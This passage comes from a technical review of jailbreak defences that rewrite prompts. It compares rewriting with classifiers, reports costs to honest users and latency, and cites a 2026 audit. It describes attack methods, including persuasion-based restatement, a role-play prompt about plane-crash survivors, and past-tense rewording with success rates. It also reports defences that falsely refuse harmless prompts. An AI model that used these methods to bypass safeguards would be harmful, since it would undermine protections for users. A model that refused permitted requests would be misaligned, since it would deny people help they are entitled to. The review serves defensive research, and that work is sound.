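*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) comes closest to comparing detection with changing the prompt. It tests five kinds of attack on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, with 5 to 80 tries per request, and measures the effect on AlpacaEval with three newer models. The table gives the average relative change in each.

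| Defence | Change in attack success | Change in AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, a classifier with 86 million parameters | −54.0% | −0.8% |
| WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters | −79.9% | −9.6% |
| Both classifiers, blocking if either objects | −86.7% | −9.6% |
| The best single prompt modification | −18.1% | −6.7% |
| The best combination of modifications | −30.5% | −13.9% |

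Classifiers clearly did better than modifications in Luo and Han's results. But the modifications only add text to the prompt, such as a safety reminder or example refusals, and leave the attacker's words in place. The results therefore show that a modern detector is a strong competitor, but not how it compares with summary or with a policy that chooses among rewrites.

### How far the policy generalises

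The policy was trained on GCG, PAIR and InstFollow, so the other six tests measure how well it handles unfamiliar prompts. On Vicuna, it cut the success rates of GCG and PAIR by a little over half compared with uniform sampling. For the unfamiliar attacks, the reductions were 39% for PromptRS, 64% for StrongREJECT and 56% for DAN. Scores on harmless prompts also rose on both familiar and unfamiliar tests, by 13.5 points on InstFollow and 16.2 on AlpacaEval. On GPT-3.5, the policy cut PAIR's success rate by 78%. Among the unfamiliar attacks, it cut PromptRS's success rate by 69% but DAN's by only 35%.

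The preprint has results for another unfamiliar attack, AutoDAN. On Vicuna its success rate was 44% with uniform sampling and 26% with policy sampling. On Llama 2 the rates were 10% and 0%.

These attacks are new to the policy but not very different from its training data, which included 50 readable attacks and 50 with meaningless suffixes. PromptRS combines the two types. The harmless tests are easier still, because their everyday instructions and general-knowledge questions look nothing like a jailbreak.

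A harder test would use harmless prompts that resemble attacks. If the network has learned to detect crime as a topic, it will probably summarise a student's question about how investigators trace mail fraud. If it has learned to detect role-play, it may also summarise a novelist's instructions for a scene. Ji and colleagues used JailbreakBench's harmful requests but not their harmless counterparts, which would have helped to test this. The policy's good scores on harmless prompts apply to users whose requests are plainly innocent.

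### The case for drawing at random

Uniform sampling needs no training data, no reward and no correct answers for harmless prompts. With uniform sampling, an operator can replace the target model without changing the defence, while a policy trained for the old model may favour operations that the new one performs badly. Uniform sampling is also easier to reproduce. Floyed's version has no learned policy, and Lin and colleagues' tests also used equal probabilities, so neither provides an independent check of the policy's results.

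A learned policy also gives the attacker a new target. An attacker who makes a harmful prompt resemble an ordinary instruction may get the policy to choose spelling correction, which leaves a fluent attack almost unchanged. Uniform sampling sends an average of two copies in seven through summary or markdown, regardless of how the prompt looks.

On Vicuna, though, this protection is worth less than it seems. Spelling correction on all ten copies let through 56.7% of PAIR attacks, and uniform sampling let through 46.7%. Suppose an attacker could trick the policy into using only spelling correction on a share $m$ of the attacks, with the rest succeeding at the usual 22.0%. Uniform sampling would do better only if

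$$22.0\,(1-m) + 56.7\,m > 46.7,$$

which requires $m$ to exceed about 71%. The calculation assumes that disguising the attack doesn't make it more or less persuasive. Policy sampling also kept its lead over uniform sampling when Ji and colleagues ran attacks directly against the defended models, but those attacks weren't designed to mislead the network.

A mixed rule would limit the damage from a misled policy. For example, the system could let the policy choose the operation for seven of ten copies and always summarise the other three. Every prompt would then get some strong rewrites, but three refusals can't win a vote among ten copies by themselves, and honest users would more often get an answer to a summary of their prompt. Choosing the operation uniformly at random for some of the copies would have the same drawbacks.

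### Later work on learned rewriting

The later systems closest to policy sampling learn tasks other than choosing among seven operations. *SafeRoute* (2025) trains a router that sends each prompt to a small or a large safety classifier, depending on how difficult the prompt appears to be. The router chose the large classifier most often for an attack that uses persuasive arguments and seldom for GCG, which was probably in the small classifier's training data. A similar router could decide whether a prompt needs rewriting at all.

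Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin (2025), in *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization*, train a small language model to write the new prompt itself. Training has three stages:

1. The rewriter sees jailbreak prompts and learns to reproduce the plain harmful requests behind them.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards rewrites that lead the target model to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones much as a human-written reference answer does. As with SemanticSmooth's policy, the reward has one part for each kind of prompt, and the training method is policy gradient.
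3. The rewriter keeps learning while in use. Whenever the target model refuses, the system treats the prompt as harmful and trains the rewriter to make that refusal more reliable.

Kaneko and colleagues excluded the attack under test from the first two stages and ran it against the defended model. On Llama 3, PAIR succeeded 98% of the time with no defence, 90% with a fixed paraphrase and 61% with the learned rewriter. Learning during use lowered the rewriter's rate to 31%. On GPT-4o-mini, the rates were 69%, 66%, 43% and 30%, in the same order. For harmless prompts, the learned rewriter also brought the target model's output closer to the reference answers than it was with no defence, though similarity to a reference is a weaker test than correctness.

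These results favour learning over a fixed paraphrase, and they come from newer models than SemanticSmooth used. They don't settle whether a policy should choose among fixed operations, because the rewriter can produce any text and wasn't compared with randomly drawn operations. The third stage also carries a risk for honest users. If the target model wrongly refuses a harmless prompt, the system trains the rewriter to cause more such refusals. Training on earlier harmless examples reduces this risk but may not remove it.

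Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, take nearly the opposite approach and apply one learned rule to every prompt. The rule inserts punctuation at set positions, so "How to make a bomb?" gains brackets, quotation marks and slashes scattered among its words. They found the rule with genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and mutates the most successful rules. Testing 50 rules per generation on 230 prompts over 105 generations took about 1.2 million answers from the target model. Applying the finished rule requires no vote and no extra model calls.

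They tested the rule on 33 open models, including Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with 22 kinds of attack. A judge scored each answer from 0 (no help) to 10 (full compliance). The share of answers scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%, while the average score for answers to harmless questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35. The attacks were ready-made and were not adapted to the defence.

A single fixed rule can preserve answers to short harmless questions without first deciding whether a prompt is an attack. But Reš and colleagues point out that they haven't shown that learning is necessary, because they didn't compare their rule with inserting the same amount of punctuation at random.

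## What do rewrites cost honest users?

A defence that rewrites every prompt also rewrites harmless ones, so honest users may get worse answers and wait longer. Policy sampling reduces answer quality less than uniform sampling because it tends to pick a mild operation for an ordinary prompt, but even a mild operation can change the request.

### How a rewrite goes wrong

Ji and colleagues print all seven rewrites that Vicuna produced for a harmless prompt from InstFollow. The prompt was a request for a detailed review of the film *The Social Network*, in English and entirely in lower case.

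| Operation | What happened to the request |
|---|---|
| Spelling correction | "English" became "english" |
| Past tense | "Write" became "Wrote" |
| Synonyms | "review" became "critique"; both constraints survived |
| Translation | both constraints survived in French |
| Paraphrase | both constraints survived in new words |
| Summary | the demand for English disappeared |
| Markdown | both constraints survived under a "requirement" heading |

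The summary dropped a constraint, which probably does no harm here, since a model will normally answer an English prompt in English. The loss is more damaging for another InstFollow prompt, which asks for a poem about missed classes in four sections, each labelled "SECTION" and a number. The summary and markdown versions kept the four sections but lost the labels, and Vicuna's answers to both versions began without a label.

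The past-tense rewrite turns an instruction into a report. "Wrote a detailed review of the movie" doesn't ask for anything, so the target model has to infer that the user still wants a review. This happens because the operation's rules require the rewriter to put every verb into the past tense, and most requests begin with an imperative. Vicuna didn't follow the rules consistently. The poem prompt remained an instruction only because Vicuna left "Write" unchanged.

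Rewriting can also change text that the user wanted kept verbatim. One prompt asked for a poem ending with the exact phrase "Can I get my money back for the classes I missed?" Synonym replacement turned this into a question about reclaiming "the funds expended", and Vicuna ended the poem with the new wording. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased the same prompt by Jain and colleagues' method, it kept the demand for an exact statement but reworded the statement.

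Correcting a prompt's spelling could defeat the purpose of the request. Suppose a user asks a model to list the mistakes in "Their going to the libary tomorow". If a spelling corrector first changed the sentence to "They're going to the library tomorrow", the model would truthfully reply that there are no mistakes. A more accurate corrector would make this outcome more likely.

Finally, the rewriter may fail to rewrite the prompt. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a harmless instruction instead of paraphrasing it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Ji and colleagues had similar trouble with Llama 2, which sometimes copied its input in full. They changed the input format and added orders such as "Don't answer it" to some of the rewriting instructions. The rewriter may also refuse. If a nurse asks which dose of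 a drug is lethal and the rewriter apologises, the target model receives the apology instead of the question.

### What each operation costs

Ji and colleagues measured the losses on four harmless tests. The table gives Vicuna-13B's percentage scores, again with ten rewritten copies of each prompt and a vote. The last row instead shows Jain and colleagues' defence, which uses a single paraphrase by GPT-3.5.

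| Operation | InstFollow | AlpacaEval | OpenBookQA | PiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.8 | 86.9 | 76.4 | 68.4 |
| Spelling correction | 42.9 | 81.9 | 74.6 | 66.8 |
| Past tense | 42.0 | 79.9 | 76.2 | 64.2 |
| Synonyms | 37.8 | 74.5 | 68.8 | 63.6 |
| Translation | 30.1 | 65.7 | 67.4 | 54.8 |
| Paraphrase | 40.7 | 76.0 | 70.2 | 49.6 |
| Summary | 29.1 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 58.4 |
| Markdown | 35.8 | 60.1 | 64.4 | 52.4 |
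| One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 29.8 | 72.2 | 55.2 | 34.8 |

Spelling correction lowers scores the least overall. Three of these tests have about 500 prompts each, so their scores have a margin of error of roughly four points and some of the losses could be noise, but scores fell on all four tests. Rewriting prompts in the past tense does surprisingly little harm, given that it can turn a request into a report, so Vicuna must usually have inferred the original request.

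Summary has the lowest InstFollow score, as expected, since it shortens prompts full of constraints. But it beats paraphrase on PiQA by nearly nine points. Each PiQA question gives two possible solutions to a practical problem, so guessing would score about 50%. Paraphrase brought Vicuna down to that level, and the single paraphrase by GPT-3.5 scored only 34.8%. Choosing between the two options at random wouldn't produce a score that low, so many answers must have picked neither. The rewriter may have merged the two options or left one out, but the paper doesn't examine the errors.

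GPT-3.5 was a stronger model than Vicuna, but rewriting lowered its scores more in some cases. Spelling correction cut its InstFollow score from 64.3% to 53.8%, and markdown cut its PiQA score from 81.2% to 41.8%. On Llama 2, spelling correction cut InstFollow from 44.7% to 29.7%. Ji and colleagues attribute Llama 2's larger losses to its poorer understanding of the rewriting instructions, which is consistent with their trouble getting it to rewrite at all.

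In 2023, Jain and colleagues found that paraphrasing prompts once lowered the AlpacaEval score by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco. They suspect that part of the drop came from cases in which GPT-3.5 answered the prompt instead of paraphrasing it. They expected a larger drop for prompts that teach a task through worked examples, but didn't test this. Because of these losses, they thought it most realistic to paraphrase only the prompts that a detector has flagged.

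### Lost meaning or false refusals?

A lower score doesn't reveal whether the system misunderstood harmless prompts or refused them. Suppose a model gets a share $a_0$ of a test right with no defence. With the defence, it refuses a share $r$ and gets a share $c$ of the remainder right. The loss is then

$$a_0 - (1-r)\,c = (a_0 - c) + r\,c,$$

where the first term is accuracy lost on prompts that the model answers and the second is the cost of refusals. Vicuna's fall from 46.8% to 29.1% on InstFollow under summary would fit no refusals at all and a large loss of accuracy. It would also fit refusals of 38% of the prompts and no loss of accuracy on the rest.

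The second explanation is unlikely for SemanticSmooth, because its vote outweighs a few stray refusals but can't correct an answer to a distorted question. A defence that uses a single paraphrase has no vote to outweigh a refusal.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy and refusals separately across 11 defences and six open models. Its paraphrase defence follows Jain and colleagues. The table shows accuracy before and after paraphrasing on three of the models. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, IFEval is the test that Ji and colleagues call InstFollow, and MMLU-Pro contains hard multiple-choice questions, mostly with ten options.

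| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81% → 64% | 55% → 32% | 80% → 65% |
| IFEval | 75% → 18% | 51% → 19% | 54% → 19% |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 53% → 12% | 42% → 8% | 49% → 29% |
| MMLU-Pro, law | 31% → 26% | 24% → 8% | 31% → 22% |
| MMLU-Pro, mathematics | 48% → 22% | 26% → 11% | 56% → 27% |

These losses are much larger than those in the 2023 and 2025 papers, and several scores are close to chance. In this study, paraphrasing damaged meaning much more than it provoked refusals. On real, safe queries from the Open Assistant collection, Llama's full refusals rose from 1.6% to 5.1% and its partial refusals from 5.1% to 11.0%. Even if refusals were as common on IFEval and each one spoiled an otherwise correct answer, they would explain at most about 16 of the 57 points Llama lost there. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, Llama's full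 refusals fell from 4.8% to 2.8%.

The size of the IFEval loss is still unexplained. SmoothLLM scatters random characters through the prompt, yet it lowered Llama's score on the same test by only about 10 points. Ji and colleagues found the reverse on Vicuna, where scattered replacement cut the score to 18.7% and paraphrase only to 40.7%. A paraphraser that often answers the prompt instead of rewording it, or rewords text the user wanted verbatim, could produce scores like Llama's. If so, better instructions to the rewriter might recover much of the loss.

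*SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review with its own experiments on Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, reports a different mix of costs. In one comparison, paraphrasing raised refusals of harmless prompts from 8.0% to 33.2% and cut accuracy from 94.4% to 78.4%. Operators therefore can't assume that paraphrasing will leave refusals unchanged just because it did with a different model and rewriting instructions.

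### Measuring drift directly

The tests above detect drift only through its effect on the answer. Comparing the two prompts is cheaper and also works for requests with no correct answer. The usual tool is an embedding model, such as the sentence encoder in SemanticSmooth's policy network. The similarity of two prompts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$:

$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

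A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. An operator could discard any rewrite that scores below a threshold such as 0.95 and send the original prompt instead.

This check can miss a small change that reverses a sentence's meaning, because the score may barely move. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a sentence saying that scholarship funding "may be available" with one saying it "may very well be available", and reports a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98, even though they then contradicted each other.

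*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to how embedding models learn. They represent a word by the words around it, and "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" appear in similar contexts. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested a range of general-purpose models on a simple negation example, and most failed.

Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 of them on matching texts by their numerical details. The average accuracy was 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5, and accuracy on four-digit whole numbers was no better than guessing. A rewrite that changed a budget from 1,500 to 5,100 would therefore probably pass a similarity check.

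In one of Ji and colleagues' French translations, Vicuna mistranslated the question in the detective story about the poisoned businessman. It changed the question from how a killer could have made the death look natural to how someone could have poisoned the man "et le rendre apparent", which means "and make it apparent". The similarity score would probably still be high, because nearly everything else in the story survived. That prompt was an attack, but a translator that makes this mistake can also make it in an honest user's question about medicine or tax.

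Entailment is a stricter test. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second. Since a command is neither true nor false, the check first has to restate each prompt as a claim about what the user wants. For the film review, "the user wants a review in English and in lower case" implies "the user wants a review in lower case", but the second claim doesn't imply the first, which shows that the rewrite lost a constraint. "The user wrote a review" neither implies the original claim nor follows from it.

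An entailment check can miss changes to wording that the user wanted kept exact. Suppose a user asks for a poem that ends with a specific phrase asking for a refund, and the rewriter changes the phrase to ask for money back. The two phrases mean much the same, so the rewrite would pass an entailment check in both directions. Comparing the numbers, quotations and code in the two prompts character by character would catch the change. However, a rule that the rewriter must leave quoted text alone would let an attacker protect an adversarial suffix by putting it in quotation marks.

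Task accuracy remains the best evidence where correct answers exist, because it counts only drift that changes whether an answer is correct. It's most informative when researchers compare each prompt's result before and after rewriting and read the prompts whose answers went from right to wrong. The papers above report only totals.

### Requests that rewriting is likely to damage

Ji and colleagues' four harmless tests consist of short requests in ordinary English. Code, long documents and non-standard English give a rewriter more to get wrong, though there is less evidence on them, and much of it is indirect.

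Rewriting is likely to harm coding tasks, because code depends on exact text. The closest measurement is in *DistillGuard* (2026), which studies ways to stop competitors from training a model on another model's answers. One method, paraphrasing the answers, lowered scores by 0.09 to 0.12 on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, and barely affected mathematics. But Zhang and colleagues found losses of 15 to 23 points on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, when the defence paraphrased the questions. This may be because a paraphrased question can lose a number that the model needs, while a paraphrased solution can keep its final number intact.

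A cap on paraphrase length can cut off long prompts. Jain and colleagues capped each paraphrase at 100 tokens, while the ordinary prompts in Shen and colleagues' collection average roughly 370. Under that cap, a user who pastes in an essay for editing would get comments on a fragment. An operator can raise the cap, but summarising would cause a similar problem at any length, because it would replace the essay with a description of it.

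*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google report, discusses paraphrasing emails and other retrieved text that might contain hidden instructions. The average quality score on harmless prompts was 0.305 with paraphrasing and 0.287 without it. The report predicts a significant loss of quality for complicated or detailed prompts, and a larger one if the paraphraser is a weaker model, but no loss appeared in the average. This is one of the few results that favour paraphrasing, and the system tested was more capable than the open models in the other tests.

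A rewrite could help or harm people who write in a second language. *How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) imitates a Polish beginner who spells by ear, as in "Translejt de following lajn". A corrector might make such a prompt easier to answer, but it might also guess the writer's meaning wrongly, and the writer would never see the guess. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026), a study of Japanese pupils' English, warns that language models may rewrite more than necessary and lose the learner's own structure.

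Telling a model to avoid unnecessary changes may not be enough to prevent them. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) describes a correction prompt that gives this instruction and marks which edits came from an overeager corrector and which from a cautious one. Overall performance dropped. Ji and colleagues' spelling instruction likewise tells the rewriter to keep every correct sentence, but the rewriter still changed "English" to "english".

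A corrector may also treat a regular feature of a user's dialect as a mistake. *DialectLLM* (2026) had a language model convert standard American English into other varieties, and native linguists found many of the changes too extreme or wrongly applied. The model misread one rule about tense and deleted expressions of time. A defence would convert dialect into standard English, so these error rates don't carry over. But a rewriter that dropped "yesterday" while standardising a user's grammar would change the question.

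### How long the user waits

Ji and colleagues timed the defences on Vicuna-13B. The last column is the first time divided by the second.

| Defence | One GPU | Four GPUs | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 s | 0.24 s | 3.0 |
| One paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 1.74 s | 0.32 s | 5.4 |
| SmoothLLM, scattered replacement | 7.76 s | 0.62 s | 12.5 |
| SemanticSmooth, spelling correction | 40.34 s | 2.43 s | 16.6 |
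| SemanticSmooth, markdown | 58.14 s | 3.67 s | 15.8 |
| SemanticSmooth, policy sampling | 51.38 s | 3.41 s | 15.1 |

On one GPU, policy sampling takes 51 seconds, 72 times as long as answering with no defence. SmoothLLM also answers and judges ten copies of the prompt, but its random edits take almost no time, so policy sampling's ten rewrites probably account for more than 40 of the 51 seconds.

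With four GPUs, the wait falls from 51 seconds to 3.41, which Ji and colleagues consider fast enough for real-time use. That is a fifteenfold drop, but splitting the same work among four GPUs can make it at most about four times faster, so something else must also have changed. Most likely, the four-GPU version also processes several copies together on each GPU, since the methods with many copies gained the most. If so, one GPU could do the same, and the 51-second figure overstates both the delay on a single GPU and the benefit of adding three more.

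The timings also come from 50 GCG attacks rather than honest requests. Ji and colleagues capped answers at 200 tokens for attacks, but allowed 1,024 for InstFollow and 3,072 for AlpacaEval because shorter answers scored badly. An honest user who wants a long answer would therefore wait longer, with or without the defence. The vote adds a further delay, because the system can't show the first word of an answer until it has judged enough copies to settle the outcome.

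A single rewrite takes much less computation than SmoothLLM, which raised Llama 3.1's running time and energy use by more than 400% in tests by Zhang and colleagues. They found that paraphrasing added few output tokens. However, the target model can't start until the rewrite is finished. The Gemini report contrasts this with a classifier, which can run alongside the target model while the system holds back the answer. The classifier therefore adds little or no delay for honest users.

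### Repairing the damage with another rewriter

Defences burden honest users partly by refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). The system in *LlmFixer* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works on top of an existing defence and tries to prevent these refusals by rewriting harmless prompts so that they look harmless.

The first part is a rewriter, a small GPT-2 model trained by reinforcement learning. Training rewards it when the defended model answers a harmless prompt or refuses a harmful one, and again when the answer to a harmless prompt resembles a reference answer. As printed, the formula for the first reward would favour the opposite behaviour, but the text makes the intention clear. If the defended model wrongly refuses, training also steers the rewriter away from the sensitive words that triggered the refusal.

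The second part, called a logic patch, changes the target model's internal calculations. A transformer's feed-forward layers process each token's representation separately, and the patch adds a small trainable network to them:

$$\text{FFN}'(X) = \text{FFN}(X) + \text{Patch}(X).$$

When the model refuses a harmless prompt, training updates only the patch, not the model's original weights. But the patch has to be added to the model itself, so operators who can reach the model only through an online service can't use it.

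Yu and colleagues tested the system with four defences. ICD adds example refusals to the prompt, PAT adds a trained prefix, SafeDecoding changes how the model chooses its next token, and MoGU combines a helpful version of the model with a cautious one. ICD and PAT can make answers less accurate even though they don't change the user's words. In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (2025), ICD cut Llama 2's accuracy on a set of general questions from 0.31 to 0.03 and PAT cut it to 0.02, though both slightly improved GPT-4's.

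The table gives the share of harmless but alarming prompts that each model refused, before and after adding LlmFixer.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% → 2% | 11% → 2% |
| ICD | 17% → 5% | 22% → 5% |
| PAT | 48% → 10% | 31% → 6% |
| SafeDecoding | 11% → 4% | 10% → 6% |
| MoGU | 13% → 0% | 15% → 2% |

Refusals fell in every case, and no attack's success rate rose by more than five percentage points on any of the three models. With PAT on Vicuna, GPT-4's average rating of the answers rose from 3.22 to 3.78. On Vicuna with no other defence, LlmFixer lowered GCG's success rate from 62% to 52% and DeepInception's from 100% to 66%, without reducing the quality of harmless answers. A rewriter trained to clarify requests can apparently avoid much of the damage that a generic paraphrase does, though these figures reflect the combined effect of the rewriter and the patch.

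None of the four defences in the experiment rewrites the user's prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that LlmFixer could repair a defence that does. LlmFixer mainly corrects false refusals, whereas the larger loss in Zhang and colleagues' tests of paraphrasing was in accuracy. LlmFixer's rewriter also runs before the target model sees the text. If it ran before SemanticSmooth, SemanticSmooth's summary could still drop the user's constraints. If it ran afterwards, it would have no access to the words the summary had removed.

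## Do rewrites stop attacks written in ordinary language, and can they make matters worse?

A fluent attack works through its meaning, so a rewriter that keeps a prompt's meaning will keep the attack too. Pratap and colleagues raise this objection to semantic smoothing in their 2026 audit of six defences, where they write that "the attack is the meaning" for such prompts.

Tests on persuasive prompts support the objection. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, trained a model to restate harmful requests using 40 everyday persuasion techniques, such as appeals to logic, authority or emotion. Paraphrasing the prompts by Jain and colleagues' method cut the attack's success rate from 92% to 34% on Llama 2, but only from 94% to 58% on GPT-3.5 and from 92% to 60% on GPT-4. In one example, the paraphrase changes most of the words in an emotional appeal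 but keeps the appeal. Zeng and colleagues suspect that paraphrasing was less effective on GPT-4 because more capable models can interpret the context whatever the wording. If so, faithful paraphrasing will protect models less as they improve.

### When an unfaithful summary helps

A summary can keep the request and drop the reasons for granting it, which may be why summary worked better than paraphrase against PAIR. Zeng and colleagues trained a summariser to remove persuasive context and keep the core request. It made their persuasive prompts less successful, but it also lowered scores on MT-bench, a test of general conversation.

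The loss on MT-bench is unsurprising, because honest users also give context. A nurse may explain why she needs to know a lethal dose, and a novelist may describe the scene in which a poisoning takes place. A summary that drops this context makes the question look more suspicious.

Some attacks also have no separate request to extract. One prompt in Pratap and colleagues' collection describes plane-crash survivors who trade knowledge with a remote village for food and shelter. It gives several survivors a dangerous speciality, forbids warnings and sets the format of their future answers. It then asks the model only for a short acknowledgement. The harmful questions in it are examples, and the real one would presumably come in a later message, so a summary that left out the story would contain almost nothing.

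### What the 2026 audit found

Pratap and colleagues tested six open-weight models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, all much newer than Vicuna. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and added some of their own. For semantic smoothing, they made seven rewritten copies of each prompt and took a majority vote. The table shows the share of conversations that produced a harmful answer and includes the two related smoothing defences for comparison.

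| Model | No defence | Semantic smoothing | Self-denoised smoothing | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56% | 62.5% | 28% | 49% |
| Phi-4 14B | 24% | 32% | 36% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 13.33% | 16.00% | 10.66% | 15.17% |

Semantic smoothing didn't lower the success rate on any model, but this doesn't prove that it raised the rate. Attacks succeeded in 80 of 600 conversations without a defence and in 192 of 1,200 with semantic smoothing. A simple two-proportion test gives

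$$z = \frac{0.1600 - 0.1333}{\sqrt{0.1511 \times 0.8489 \times \left(\frac{1}{600} + \frac{1}{1200}\right)}} \approx 1.49,$$

where 0.1511 is the success rate in both groups combined. The corresponding p-value is about 0.14, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

The result is more informative for Phi-4 and Granite, the only models on which any attacks succeeded without a defence. The combined attack success rate on these two models rose from 40% (80 of 200) to 47% (189 of 400). The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 16. The data rule out a large benefit on these prompts, but not a small one.

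This calculation treats every conversation as independent. Pratap and colleagues ran 200 conversations per model with semantic smoothing but had only 100 prompts, so each prompt probably ran twice. If the repeats added no information, the interval would be only slightly wider, running from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 17.

Pratap and colleagues also report that the copies of a given prompt tended to be all safe or all jailbroken, as they had predicted before looking at the results. They don't give the counts for this defence. Four of the six models refused nearly everything, so in about two-thirds of the conversations the copies would all be safe anyway. If the pattern also holds for the other two models, Phi-4 and Granite, making more copies wouldn't help.

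The clearest benefit in the table is on Granite, where self-denoised smoothing halved the attack success rate (p < 0.001). Pratap and colleagues suggest that masking 30% of the tokens sometimes removes enough of the role-play to weaken the attack. The same defence gave a higher success rate on Phi-4, though that increase could be due to chance.

SmoothLLM's 14-point rise on Phi-4 has a p-value of about 0.03. This is weaker evidence than the same p-value from a single test, because the audit compared 30 pairs of models and defences and didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

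### Why the audit and the earlier tests disagree

PAIR isn't the best comparison for the audit, because its prompts have already worked once on the target model and some would probably fail on a second try even without a defence. That may be why spelling correction cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna by 37 points but cut the rates for the hand-written StrongREJECT and DAN prompts by only 4 points each.

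StrongREJECT and DAN are closer to the audit's public prompts. By coincidence, their average success rate on undefended Vicuna is almost the same as the combined rate for Phi-4 and Granite.

| Test | No defence | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, Vicuna, policy sampling | 40% | 9% |
| Ji and colleagues, Vicuna, uniform sampling | 40% | 22% |
| Pratap and colleagues, Phi-4 and Granite | 40% | 47% |

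Pratap and colleagues probably didn't use the learned policy, which may account for part of the gap. They mention it when they describe SemanticSmooth, but the settings they list include only the seven copies and the vote. The policy also needs training for each target model, and they chose defences that an operator can add to a stock model without fine-tuning. The seven copies may be one per operation, though they don't say so. In that case, summary and markdown would supply only two of the four copies needed for a majority.

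Not having a policy can't explain the difference between 22% and 47%, since uniform sampling doesn't use one either. A plausible cause is that the tests used different models. In Ji and colleagues' tests, the target model wrote its own rewrites, and Vicuna sometimes lost parts of the prompt. A newer model that follows the rewriting instructions more closely would preserve more of an attacker's story. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by giving Vicuna's rewrites to Phi-4.

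The prompts also differ, because many jailbreaks that worked on Vicuna no longer work on newer models, and the audit's successes come from those that still do. Rewriting some of them may also have odd effects. For example, if a rewrite of the plane-crash prompt dropped the final request for a short acknowledgement, the model might start answering the example questions. That would raise the measured success rate even though the story was no more persuasive.

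Some of the gap could also come from how answers are judged. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 330 answers from GPT-4o mini that contained no stock refusal and labelled by hand whether each fully answered the harmful question. Only about 22% did. Eight existing judging methods agreed with the labels in 29% to 81% of cases, and one that relies on Llama Guard, a safety classifier, identified none of the successful attacks. Their own method, which extracts the relevant parts of an answer before judging it, was right in 97% of cases.

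Pratap and colleagues scored answers using a version of Llama Guard with their own instructions, and three people checked a sample of its labels. If this judge still tended to miss harmful content inside a story, rewriting might make that content plainer and so raise the measured success rate, even if the model gave no more help. Ji and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge, and its errors may be biased in a different direction. Scoring both sets of answers with one judge would show how much the difference in judges matters.

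### Putting a request into the past tense

Pratap and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing may sometimes put a request into a form the model hasn't learned to refuse. They don't trace individual prompts to show this, but research on verb tense makes it plausible.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did the same things in the past. They tried up to 20 versions of each request and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 judged that at least one version had worked. They then repeated the test with questions about the future.

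| Target model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Part of the increase comes from having 20 tries, but one past-tense version was enough for 57% of requests on GPT-4o. With a stricter Llama 3 judge, GPT-4o's attack success rate over 20 tries was 65% instead of 88%. The answers from o1-preview, an early reasoning model, were often less specific than a real attacker would want.

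Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible explanations for the difference between past-tense and future-tense requests. Refusal training may include more examples about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or models may treat questions about history as less harmful. The reasoning summaries of o1 models support the second explanation. They often described a request as potentially harmful, but the models then answered it as a question about history.

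*ASGuard* (2025) reports similar evidence from inside Llama 3.1. Certain attention heads respond differently to past and present tense, and a simple classifier can identify the tense from their activations. *ASGuard* interprets this to mean that the model still detects the harm, but the signal for a historical question prevents a refusal.

The weakness persisted in later models. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus on 60 harmful requests set in West Africa, about topics such as fraud, exam cheating and home-made guns, each written in several tenses. Across the three models and two languages, 15.6% of answers were safe in the past tense, 40.0% in the present and 57.2% in the future. The low figure for the present tense suggests that many of the requests were mild or the judge was strict, so the differences between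 tenses are more informative than the absolute rates. *PAST2HARM* (2026) found the same ranking of tenses for image generators. With eight tries, past-tense requests succeeded 41% of the time on GPT-Image-2, and future-tense requests 20%.

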